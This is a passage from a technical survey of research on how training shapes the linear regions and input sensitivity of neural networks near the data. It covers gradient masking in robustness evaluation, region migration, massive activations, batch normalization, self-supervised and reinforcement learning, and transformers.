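Gamba and colleagues compared region density and absolute deviation in VGG8, a convolutional network with eight layers, and ResNet18, a deeper one with shortcuts between layers. They used 1,024 closed paths through shifted copies of training images, with an algorithm that locates region boundaries directly instead of sampling equally spaced points. The rank correlation between the two measures was weak, between $-0.15$ and $0.27$ depending on the network and training setup.

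The networks were also trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% to 100% noisy labels, which require a more complicated function. Absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on almost every path in both ResNet18 and VGG8. Region density rose on most paths in ResNet18 but fell on almost every path in VGG8.

On 79% to 100% of the paths, the networks had more regions after training than before. This is compatible with the drop that Novak and colleagues found, since they compared different places in the input space, while these paths all stay near the data. Training could add boundaries around the images and even more elsewhere. But the result makes it harder to describe training as removing complexity near the data.

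A low region count can even be a sign that training failed. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of 32 ReLU units on random points in a square with random labels, and counted their regions exactly. The networks started with about 1,150 regions. With 500 points, the count grew to about 4,200 over 50,000 passes through the data. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 41, and the networks failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. Novak and colleagues' networks did fit their data, so they didn't fail in this way.

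### Sensitivity of the logits

Measuring the norm of the logit Jacobian along the same ellipses would be a more direct test than counting transitions, but Novak and colleagues plotted only the softmax version. The logit norm is less closely linked to test performance, which suggests that confidence contributes to the correlation between the softmax Jacobian norm and generalization. If so, the softmax norm is partly measuring uncertainty. It could still help predict generalization, because a network that is undecided about many test images will probably misclassify many of them.

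*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* reports the opposite ranking. Its main measure, $S$, comes from adding Gaussian noise to the input, averaging the resulting changes over all the outputs, and taking the variance of that average. For four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the correlations with test loss were:

| Measure | After softmax | Before softmax |
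|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| $S$ | 0.381 | 0.648 |

The proposed explanation is that confident mistakes make the softmax Jacobian misleadingly small. The two results also measure generalization differently. Novak and colleagues used the generalization gap, which depends on accuracy, while this comparison uses test loss, which also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all logits by $\alpha$ leaves the accuracy unchanged, but it divides $S$ by $\alpha^2$ and the test loss by roughly $\alpha$. A network with larger logits can therefore have a higher $S$ and a higher test loss without making more errors.

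The same work examined the effect of confidence using temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. In networks trained on part of MNIST, the correlation between $S$ and the error rate was $-0.757$ before scaling, so networks with more sensitive logits tended to make fewer errors. After scaling, there was almost no correlation ($0.087$). The correlation between $S$ and test loss stayed high, falling from $0.958$ to $0.841$.

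$S$ has another weakness when we compute it from logits. It depends only on the change in the average logit, so if one logit rises and another falls by the same amount, the probabilities change but $S$ is unaffected.

We can avoid the problem of scale by dividing the lead of the correct class by the slope of that lead:

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla(z_y - z_j)\|}.$$

Within a linear region, this is the exact distance to a tie with class $j$. In the worked example, the distance at $(0.5, 0.25)$ is $0.75/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.335$, and multiplying both logits by ten does not change it.

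### Gradient masking

Confident outputs can also mislead researchers who test robustness by attacking a network. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input:

$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = -\frac{\nabla p_y}{p_y}.$$

When $p_y$ is close to one, this gradient is about as small as $\nabla p_y$, so the saturation that lowers the Jacobian norm also weakens the gradient that an attack relies on. Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist within the allowed distance.

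Many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient does not always stop them. Rounding is a bigger problem. Networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, for which the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. If the correct class's logit is 17 higher than another's, the other class's term in the softmax sum is only $e^{-17} \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}$ times as large as the correct one's, and rounding removes it. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly one, and the loss is exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues found that this happens earlier in training with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers.

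At that stage the wrong classes can still contribute a tiny gradient, but with even larger logits this disappears too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) gives an example from networks that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the logits were $49.2$ and $-48.6$. The probability of the wrong class should be about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. A similar image with logits of $18.5$ and $-18.1$ still had a nonzero gradient.

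These networks were trained in the ordinary way, with no defense against attacks. Mahmood and colleagues attacked them with a variant of projected gradient descent. They used either the cross-entropy loss or the difference between the two logits, which bypasses softmax. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that ResNet-20, a convolutional network, still classified correctly. The columns give the largest allowed change per pixel, as a fraction of the full range from black to white.

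| Training images | Loss in the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a limit of 255/255, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, so no working classifier can be 100% robust. True robustness also cannot rise from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit increases, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

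Zero gradients do not prove that a network is fragile, either. The network trained only on clear marks had zero gradients on all 1,000 images in a related test, yet it withstood the logit-based attack almost completely up to 16/255.

Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss can restore the gradients without changing any prediction. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows this on a CIFAR-10 network. With the original logits, the gradient vanished for almost every input value and projected gradient descent was ineffective. Rescaling the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) derives a scaling factor that minimizes rounding errors in the gradient. Attacks using this factor were stronger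 than those using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

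## Why does training make the function flatter around the data?

The training loss depends on a network's outputs at the training images, not on how quickly those outputs change nearby. Cross-entropy rewards confident outputs, which flattens the softmax probabilities, but it does not directly reward flatter logits or fewer transitions. Researchers have tried to explain the flattening near the data by the movement of region boundaries, the size of the weights and the behavior of the optimizer. Each explanation has some support, but none accounts for the whole effect.

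### How region boundaries move

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked region boundaries throughout training. They estimated local complexity near an input $x$ by counting the units whose boundaries pass close to it. They chose $P$ random perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_P$ and sent the $2P$ points $x \pm r v_p$ through the network. They counted a unit if it was on at some of these points and off at others, which means its boundary cuts through the neighborhood. Most of their experiments used 25 directions and $r = 0.005$.

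In the three-unit network from the worked example, we place four points around $(0.3, 0.3)$, two along each axis. No unit switches between the points when $r = 0.2$, so the count is 0, but all three units switch when $r = 0.5$, which raises the count to 3.

The test is exact for the shape the points span in the first layer. Later layers receive a distorted version of this shape, so the count becomes approximate. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed low for $r$ up to about $0.014$. In a small MNIST network, the estimate and an exact count of the regions changed similarly over training.

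During training, local complexity around the data typically falls, rises until the network fits its training images, and then falls again. The first fall depends on the architecture and the initial weights, and it did not occur in MNIST networks whose initial weights were eight times their usual size. Humayun and colleagues call the second fall "region migration."

In one example, they trained a four-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The second fall began after about 10,000 steps. At about the same time, the network's adversarial accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly after an attack had altered them, started to rise. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy also began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it almost matched ordinary test accuracy.

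In grokking, a network begins to generalize long after it has fit its training data. Humayun and colleagues regard the late rise in adversarial accuracy as a form of grokking and call it delayed robustness.

They also drew the exact region boundaries on flat slices through three training images. Late in training, these boundaries cluster around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one MNIST network, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. This makes sense because a classifier's output has to change quickly between classes, and a piecewise linear function needs many pieces wherever it bends sharply.

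In the MNIST experiments, local complexity also fell around random points drawn uniformly from the domain of the data. The researchers infer that the boundaries gather in places that neither the data points nor the random points sample. The slices support this, but they cover only a tiny part of a 784-dimensional space.

The result at random points is similar to Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the nearest boundary was about as far from random inputs as from real images. It is compatible with Novak and colleagues' results on ellipses, because boundaries can become rarer everywhere we look and still be rarest around the data.

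The three phases may also help explain why Gamba and colleagues found more regions near the data after training than before. If training stops during the rise, or early in the second fall, the number of regions can still be higher than it was before training.

Humayun and colleagues have no theory for why the migration happens so late. The function must curve at the decision boundary, which explains where the region boundaries end up but not why they first accumulate around the training images. Migration came later when the network had to memorize more randomly labeled images and earlier when it had more correctly labeled ones, so perhaps the network needs many boundaries near individual images while it is still memorizing them.

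### Testing the late gain with stronger attacks

The main evidence for delayed robustness comes from projected gradient descent attacks, which used 100 steps for MNIST and 10 for the other datasets. Long training tends to enlarge the logits, which could mask the gradients and weaken the attack. Adversarial accuracy could then rise without the network becoming more robust.

AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, is a harder test. It gets past gradient masking in practice, according to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), though withstanding it does not prove that a network is robust. Humayun and colleagues found that robustness to AutoAttack also rises late in training.

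In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this further by training a fully connected network with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) on MNIST. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose as local complexity fell, and they saw the same pattern in language models.

Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the size of the gain is less certain. The MNIST result is for perturbations of size 0.03, whereas Humayun and colleagues' own attacks used sizes from 0.03 to 0.20. The near match between adversarial and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured using projected gradient descent attacks.

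### Very large activations as a possible cause

Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a mechanism for region migration. Late in training, a few of the values passed between layers can grow orders of magnitude larger than the others. These are called massive activations.

Suppose that a unit receives the vector $h$ from the previous layer, with weights $w$ and bias $b$. The distance from $h$ to the unit's boundary, measured in the space of that layer's inputs, is

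$$\frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

For $w = (1, 1)$, $b = -1$ and $h = (0.5, 0.25)$, this distance is about $0.18$. If the first entry of $h$ grows to 50, the distance becomes about $34.8$, and small changes in $h$ no longer switch the unit.

Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation can push every boundary beyond any chosen distance. They assume that this activation dominates the other entries in every layer, and that every unit's weight on it is large enough. Residual connections help meet the first condition because they carry the large value from layer to layer.

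Earlier research on language models found that massive activations are often nearly the same for every input and act like fixed biases. If this is also true of image classifiers, the affected units would stay on or off for most inputs, whether or not those inputs are near the data. This could help explain why local complexity also falls around random points.

To test the mechanism, the researchers removed the largest activation entering the last layer of an MNIST network. This raised the number of regions in a slice through training images from 3,083 to 4,558. In a small image transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0. The share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Setting four random activations to zero had almost no effect.

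This is evidence that massive activations help keep boundaries away from the data. The comparison with random activations is a weak test, though, because removing a small value disturbs the network much less than removing a huge one. Removing the largest activations also reduced the transformer's ordinary accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the network. Fahradyan and colleagues do not know why training produces massive activations.

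### Bounds on local complexity

Patel and Montúfar approach the second fall through theory. Write $f(x)$ for the expected density of boundaries at an input $x$ when every bias receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their local complexity, LC, is the average of $f$ over the data distribution, which is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\,\rho_i(z_i(x))\big].$$

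Here $z_i(x)$ is the weighted sum of unit $i$'s inputs before the bias is added, and $\rho_i$ is the Gaussian density centered on the value where the unit switches. The sum leaves out units that cannot affect the output at $x$.

For the three-unit network with $\sigma = 0.25$, the units contribute about $0.22$, $0.97$ and $1.37$ at $(0.5, 0.25)$, so $f$ is about $2.55$. At $(1, 0.5)$, which is twice as far from each boundary, $f$ is $0.52$.

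Patel and Montúfar first connect local complexity to the rank of the network's features. For each layer $l$, they take the Jacobian of the layer's weighted sums with respect to the input. Its rank is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds at that point. With $\mathrm{LR}_l$ for the average rank over the data and $n_0$ for the number of inputs, their bound is

$$\mathrm{LC} \le n_0\, C_{\text{bias}}\, C_{\text{grad}} \sum_l \sqrt{\mathrm{LR}_l}.$$

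$C_{\text{bias}} = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ is the peak of the noise density, and $C_{\text{grad}}$ is an upper bound on the gradient of any unit. A network that is insensitive to most input directions therefore has a lower upper bound on its local complexity. But the factor $n_0$ is 784 for MNIST, so this bound can be far above the true local complexity.

In an experiment with artificial Gaussian data, the two quantities fell together late in training. The correlation between them was 0.85 in layer two, 0.96 in layer three and 0.99 in layer four. On MNIST, the rank changed in a more complicated way.

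### Fewer boundaries and flatter logits

The second connection is to total variation, which Patel and Montúfar define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data, $\mathrm{TV} = \mathbb{E}\|\nabla N(x)\|$. Here $N$ is the network's raw output, before any softmax.

By the chain rule, the gradient of $N$ is no longer than the summed gradients of the units in layer $l$, multiplied by a constant $C_l$. This constant is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change after that layer. Patel and Montúfar apply this to all $L$ layers and obtain

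$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\max_l C_l}{L\,c}\,\big(\mathrm{LC} + \text{correction terms}\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the noise.

If the amplification factors stay the same, reducing local complexity lowers the upper bound on total variation. But these factors can change during training, for example when the last layer's weights grow, so having few boundaries does not guarantee flat logits.

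In the experiments, total variation did not always fall with local complexity. When MNIST networks started with weights twice the usual size, both measures fell late in training and adversarial accuracy rose. With weights of the usual initial size, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute the increase to larger amplification factors and acknowledge that their theory does not fully describe the dynamics. Having steeper logits does not necessarily make a network less robust if the correct class's lead grows by at least as much.

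A sufficiently low total variation provably rules out adversarial examples in a small neighborhood, but only for a network with a single input variable. With many input variables, the output can change sharply along a narrow path that adds almost nothing to the total variation.

### Weight decay and the timing of the fall

The third connection is to the size of the weights. Smaller weights limit the length of each unit's gradient. Patel and Montúfar bound local complexity by a constant times $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the norm of all the network's parameters and $L$ is the number of layers.

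Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, may help explain the flattening. In the account that Patel and Montúfar adopt, the weights first stay close to their initial values, and the boundaries hardly move. Later, weight decay pulls the network toward solutions with a smaller norm. In this later phase, local complexity is at most proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

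Patel and Montúfar present this as a heuristic because the result they borrow assumes a smooth network, and ReLU networks have kinks. They also expect a better bound is possible, since theirs doesn't use the data distribution. Their bound therefore cannot explain why a function would be flatter near the data than elsewhere.

The evidence on weight decay is mixed. In Patel and Montúfar's MNIST experiments, local complexity fell earlier and ended lower when weight decay was stronger. The quantity in their bound accounted for about 70% of the variation in the final values. Humayun and colleagues found no consistent effect on timing, and in one MNIST comparison, stronger weight decay delayed robustness. Their ResNet18 went through region migration on CIFAR-10 without any weight decay, so weight decay is not necessary for it. They also saw local complexity fall and then rise early in training,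 which fits poorly with an early phase in which boundaries hardly move.

The definition creates another difficulty, because smaller weights can lower this measure without moving any boundary. If we divide the weights and biases of the three-unit network's hidden layer by ten and multiply its output weights by ten, the network computes the same function with the same boundaries. But with $\sigma = 0.25$, the density at $(0.5, 0.25)$ falls from $2.55$ to $0.54$, because the noise is now large compared with the biases and spreads each boundary over a wider area.

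### Where stochastic gradient descent can settle

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. Ma and Ying (2021) argue in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* that SGD can only settle on functions that are fairly flat around the training data.

For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$ and curvature $h$, a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta h)w$. If $h$ is larger than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. With a learning rate of $0.1$, the optimizer can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most 20.

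Suppose a network with a single output $f$ fits all its training examples exactly under squared loss. The curvature of the loss along one weight is then the average, over the training examples, of the squared derivative of $f$ with respect to that weight. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights therefore barely change the outputs at the training examples.

The first layer connects this to the input. It multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, so a small change to $x$ has the same effect as some small change to $W_1$. If $g$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$, then

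$$\nabla_x f = W_1^\top g, \qquad \nabla_{W_1} f = g\,x^\top,$$

and therefore

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|.$$

If the output is insensitive to the first-layer weights, it is also insensitive to the input, unless $W_1$ is very large or $x$ is very small.

Random batches make the condition stricter because the optimizer must stay stable under the noise they add. For example, one of Ma and Ying's conditions limits the average fourth power of the derivative with respect to each weight to $4B/\eta^2$, where $B$ is the batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches lower this limit.

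On this account, the effect would be local because stability constrains the function only at the training examples, the only inputs that enter the loss. Ma and Ying extend the bound to small neighborhoods around them by assuming that the derivatives with respect to the weights do not grow too much when the weights change slightly. The argument gives no reason to expect a flat function far from the data.

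They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input were strongly correlated across solutions. Both were lower after training with higher learning rates or smaller batches. These comparisons are cleaner than Novak and colleagues' comparison of mini-batch with full-batch training because they change the batch size without replacing the optimizer.

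The bound has several weaknesses:

- It depends on the norm of $W_1$, which can be made arbitrarily large in a ReLU network by shrinking a later layer to compensate. In practice, SGD tends to keep the layers balanced. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had nearly leveled off by the end.
- In its simplest form, it adds up a limit of $2/\eta$ for every weight, so it becomes looser as the network grows. It therefore cannot explain why larger networks are often less sensitive. The versions with higher powers depend less on network size.
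- It assumes squared loss, whereas Novak and colleagues used cross-entropy. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the outputs become confident, so an optimizer could settle on a solution with steep logits.

Noise may also delay robustness. When Humayun and colleagues increased the batch size from 64 to 512 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robustness appeared earlier. They suggest that the larger batch reduces noise, which lets the boundaries migrate sooner. This does not directly contradict Ma and Ying, who measured the sensitivity of the final solution and not how soon robustness appeared. Humayun and colleagues also used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

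Training may make the function flatter around the data for more than one reason. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, study geometric complexity, the average squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over the training data. They argue from theory and experiments that many common training choices control it, including weight penalties, a preference for flat minima, added noise and the choice of initial weights. Several of these can act at once, so removing one may not eliminate the effect.

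### Making the best use of a limited slope

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, ask which Jacobian would give the lowest loss if its size were limited. Within a linear region, the logits are $f(x) = Jx + b$. We can split each row of $J$ into a part that points along $x$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds nothing to $Jx$, but it uses up some of the allowed norm. The best Jacobian therefore has the form

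$$J = c\,x^\top,$$

where $c$ is a vector with one entry per class. The logits then change only along the direction of $x$ and are completely flat in all directions at right angles to it. Walker and colleagues call this normal alignment.

At $(0.5, 0.25)$, the network in the worked example has logits $1$ and $0.25$, and the squared Frobenius norm of its logit Jacobian is $5$. An aligned Jacobian gives the same logits with a squared norm of only $3.4$:

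$$J = \begin{pmatrix}3.2\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.8\\0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If this map applied everywhere, the nearest point where the classes tie would be $0.559$ away instead of $0.335$. Walker and colleagues prove that alignment maximizes this distance when the offset $b$ is limited relative to the slope. But they extend the affine map at $x$ beyond its own region, and a real network may switch to a steeper map before the input reaches the tie.

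The theory applies to "sparse" data, where a network can change its loss on one training example without affecting the others. It fits less well when examples lie close together. In the MNIST experiments, alignment weakened as data augmentation increased.

Fitting the data does not by itself make the function flat. The part of $J$ at right angles to $x$ does not affect the output at $x$, so the loss there provides no gradient to remove it. Something else has to remove it, such as weight decay, noise or nearby training examples.

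Walker and colleagues flatten the function deliberately by penalizing the change in the logits under small Gaussian noise, which approximates a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian. They tested the penalty on tasks where networks generalize late, with ten random initializations for each. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, the average time to reach their criterion for grokking fell from 2,070 passes through the data to 329. Across all five setups, training was 1.5 to 20 times faster.

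Compared with a correlation, this is stronger evidence that a smaller Jacobian can help a network generalize, at least on tasks with delayed generalization. It does not show that ordinary training shrinks the Jacobian by the same mechanism.

### Why would wide networks be flatter?

Novak and colleagues conjectured that large networks have many robust ways to fit the same images, so training is more likely to find one. Later experiments are consistent with this. When Humayun and colleagues increased the width of an MNIST network from 20 to 2,000 units per layer, region migration began earlier. The peak in local complexity around the training images rose with width up to 1,000 units but was lower at 2,000, even though the wider network had twice as many units that could place a boundary there.

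Walker and colleagues found that networks with greater capacity aligned more closely with a fixed number of CIFAR-10 images. But they trained these networks for robustness, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

Neither experiment tests the conjecture directly. A wide network might be flatter because most of its solutions are flat, or because the optimizer favors the flat ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could sample weights at random instead of using gradient descent, keep those that fit a small dataset, and compare the Jacobian norms of narrow and wide networks.

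## Does the finding hold for other architectures and training methods?

Novak and colleagues studied fully connected image classifiers. Later work covers convolutional and residual networks, self-supervised training, reinforcement learning and language models, but it doesn't always measure robustness. For convolutional networks and language models, researchers have perturbed the input or the internal activations and measured how much the output changes. For self-supervised training and reinforcement learning, they have only counted linear regions, which doesn't measure how steep the function is.

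### Convolutional and residual networks

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* measures how much random input noise changes the average logit, so its results concern average-case robustness. On CIFAR-10, it compares a convolutional network and a fully connected network with about 450,000 weights each. The convolutional network was much less sensitive to the noise and had a lower test loss. Some convolutional networks were less sensitive than the fully connected networks even though they had more weights.

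Deeper, narrower networks also tended to be less sensitive than shallower, wider ones. A five-layer fully connected network with 165 units per layer was about as sensitive as a four-layer network with 500, and narrower five-layer networks were less sensitive. But the 165-unit network has less than a third as many weights as the four-layer one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

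The result may also depend on the initial weights, which came from a standard normal distribution. For an untrained ReLU network with $D$ inputs, $K$ outputs and $M$ hidden layers of $H$ units, such weights give a sensitivity of

$$S = \frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{M}\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the input noise. Doubling the width of a network with four hidden layers therefore makes it 16 times as sensitive before training. Common initialization methods prevent this by using smaller weights in wider layers.

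The link between sensitivity and test loss also appeared in fully connected networks that predict house prices. These networks have no softmax, so confident outputs cannot explain the link.

These experiments compare different networks on real data. They do not test whether a convolutional network is less sensitive near the data than elsewhere.

Humayun and colleagues address that question more directly, although they count boundaries instead of measuring slopes. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, local complexity around the data fell, rose and fell again, as it did in fully connected networks, and adversarial accuracy improved late in training. Local complexity was almost the same around training and test images, whereas in fully connected networks trained on MNIST it was higher around training images for part of training. None of these networks used batch normalization,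 which changes the result.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using the current mini-batch. If a unit's weighted sum is $z$, and $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of $z$ over the mini-batch, the unit applies its activation function to

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which start at 1 and 0.

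A ReLU unit switches where $\hat z = 0$. At the start of training this happens where $z = \mu$, so the unit's boundary passes through the mean of the mini-batch. The unit $h_3$ from the worked example switches at $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ without batch normalization. If the mini-batch consists of the points $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(1, 0.5)$, whose coordinates sum to $0.75$ and $1.5$, batch normalization moves the boundary to $x_1 + x_2 = 1.125$, halfway between them. If the bias were $-10$ instead of $-1$, the boundary would start at $x_1 + x_2 = 10$ but still move to $1.125$.

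Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) prove in *Batch Normalization Explained* that subtracting the batch mean minimizes the average squared distance between a layer's boundaries and the mini-batch, measured in that layer's input space. Once training changes the learned shift $\beta$ and scale $\gamma$, each boundary moves away from the batch mean by about $|\beta/\gamma|$ standard deviations of the batch.

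Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, counted the resulting regions exactly. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three sets of 200 points in the plane and counted the regions in a square around the center of each set. The averages for networks with 128 units were:

| Dataset | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
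|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantiles | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two moons | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random uniform | 2,953 | 5,830 |

If the boundary lines are in general position, the number of regions in the square is one, plus the number of lines that cut it, plus the number of points inside it where two lines cross. With 128 units there are only 128 lines, so almost all the additional regions come from crossings.

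Exact counts are infeasible for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but Qi and colleagues found that with batch normalization, boundaries were more likely to cut through a window around the batch mean. However, the average of many different images usually looks like none of them, so this window may contain no realistic image.

Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity around individual images. When they added batch normalization to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, local complexity was higher and its decline late in training was smaller. In both this network and a ResNet18, the late gain in adversarial accuracy disappeared or came much later. In another ResNet18 with batch normalization, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity around 1,000 test images rose throughout training.

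In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, batch normalization sharply reduced both the logits' sensitivity to random noise and the test loss. The earlier results might suggest that it makes networks more sensitive, but the findings are compatible because a function can bend slightly at many boundaries without being steep.

The initial weights may account for part of the reduction. Before training, a ReLU layer of 500 units with standard normal weights multiplies the variance of a small disturbance by about 250. Batch normalization counteracts this growth. The reduction could be smaller in networks with better-scaled initial weights.

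Batch normalization is common in convolutional classifiers, so region counts are a poor substitute for measuring their robustness.

### Self-supervised training

Self-supervised methods train a network without labels. SimCLR trains the network to map two altered copies of an image to similar vectors, and copies of different images to different vectors. SimSiam trains it only to map copies of the same image to similar vectors.

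Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared seven training methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. MoCo is a contrastive method like SimCLR, and BYOL, like SimSiam, does not push different images apart. Triplet loss and SupCon use labels to bring images of the same class together. For each method, the researchers counted the regions on a flat slice through three images from different classes:

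| Method | Labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | Yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | Yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | No | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | No | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | No | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
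| BYOL | No | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

On MNIST, SimCLR produced about a third as many regions as the classifier, and its accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower. MoCo is an exception to the general pattern because it had the lowest accuracy on both datasets and produced more regions than triplet loss on MNIST.

We can't conclude that self-supervised networks are flatter near the data. The slice is centered on a point equally far from all three images, so it includes much of the space between the classes. A lower count could mean fewer boundaries around the images, fewer between them, or both.

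The networks' accuracy was also low for MNIST, on which Hoffman and colleagues' small network reached 99%. Some of the differences in region counts may therefore reflect how well each method trained the networks.

Muthivhi and van Zyl also removed the part of SimSiam that prevents collapse, in which the network gives nearly the same output for every image. Within about 150 steps, only around 5% of the initial regions remained. A fully collapsed network would be perfectly robust but useless, so a low region count is a good sign only if the network still distinguishes between images. The study did not measure how the networks respond to noise or attacks.

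### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. Its inputs describe the current state, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints. We might expect more linear regions around frequently visited states, because smaller regions allow finer control.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four simulated movement tasks. They followed each policy's path through the space of states, counted the transitions, and divided the count by the path's length and the number of units. Their main example is HalfCheetah, a running robot.

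The density of transitions along the path of the fully trained policy rose by about 50% during training. The density fell when measured along the paths the policy took at each stage of training, mainly because early paths were very short. When the robot took random actions, the density was in the same range as on the final path and decreased only slightly.

The density therefore did not clearly drop around the states that the trained policy visits. However, the comparison with random actions is limited because an untrained policy also acts fairly randomly, so the early training data may have included the states that random actions reach.

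Cohan and colleagues also used behavior cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions of an existing policy. With this method, the density did not generally increase and was much lower than in reinforcement learning. This may be because behavior cloning uses a fixed dataset, while a reinforcement learner's data change as its policy improves. Cohan and colleagues suggest that differences in the initial weights could also matter.

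They did not measure how much the actions change when the state is slightly wrong, so their results do not show whether the policies are robust. A flat function is also not always desirable, because a robot may need to adjust its movement when a joint angle changes slightly.

### Transformers and the problem of discrete text

Language models are usually transformers. Their layers combine attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with small fully connected networks called MLP blocks. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. A GELU network has no exact linear regions, but we can still count the units whose weighted sums change sign near an input. GELU bends most sharply where the weighted sum is zero.

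Humayun and colleagues found that fully connected GELU networks trained on MNIST went through phases similar to those of ReLU networks. Boundaries also moved away from the data in a transformer that learned modular addition.

They then trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The late fall in local complexity began before test accuracy peaked, and continued while adversarial accuracy rose. On a slice through three training inputs, many boundaries lay near the data after 197 steps. After about 373,000 steps, most lay farther away, especially in the deeper layers.

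The rise in adversarial accuracy is evidence of worst-case robustness, but the attacks made small changes to the vectors that represent the text, not to the text itself. A language model splits text into tokens, which are characters or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one.

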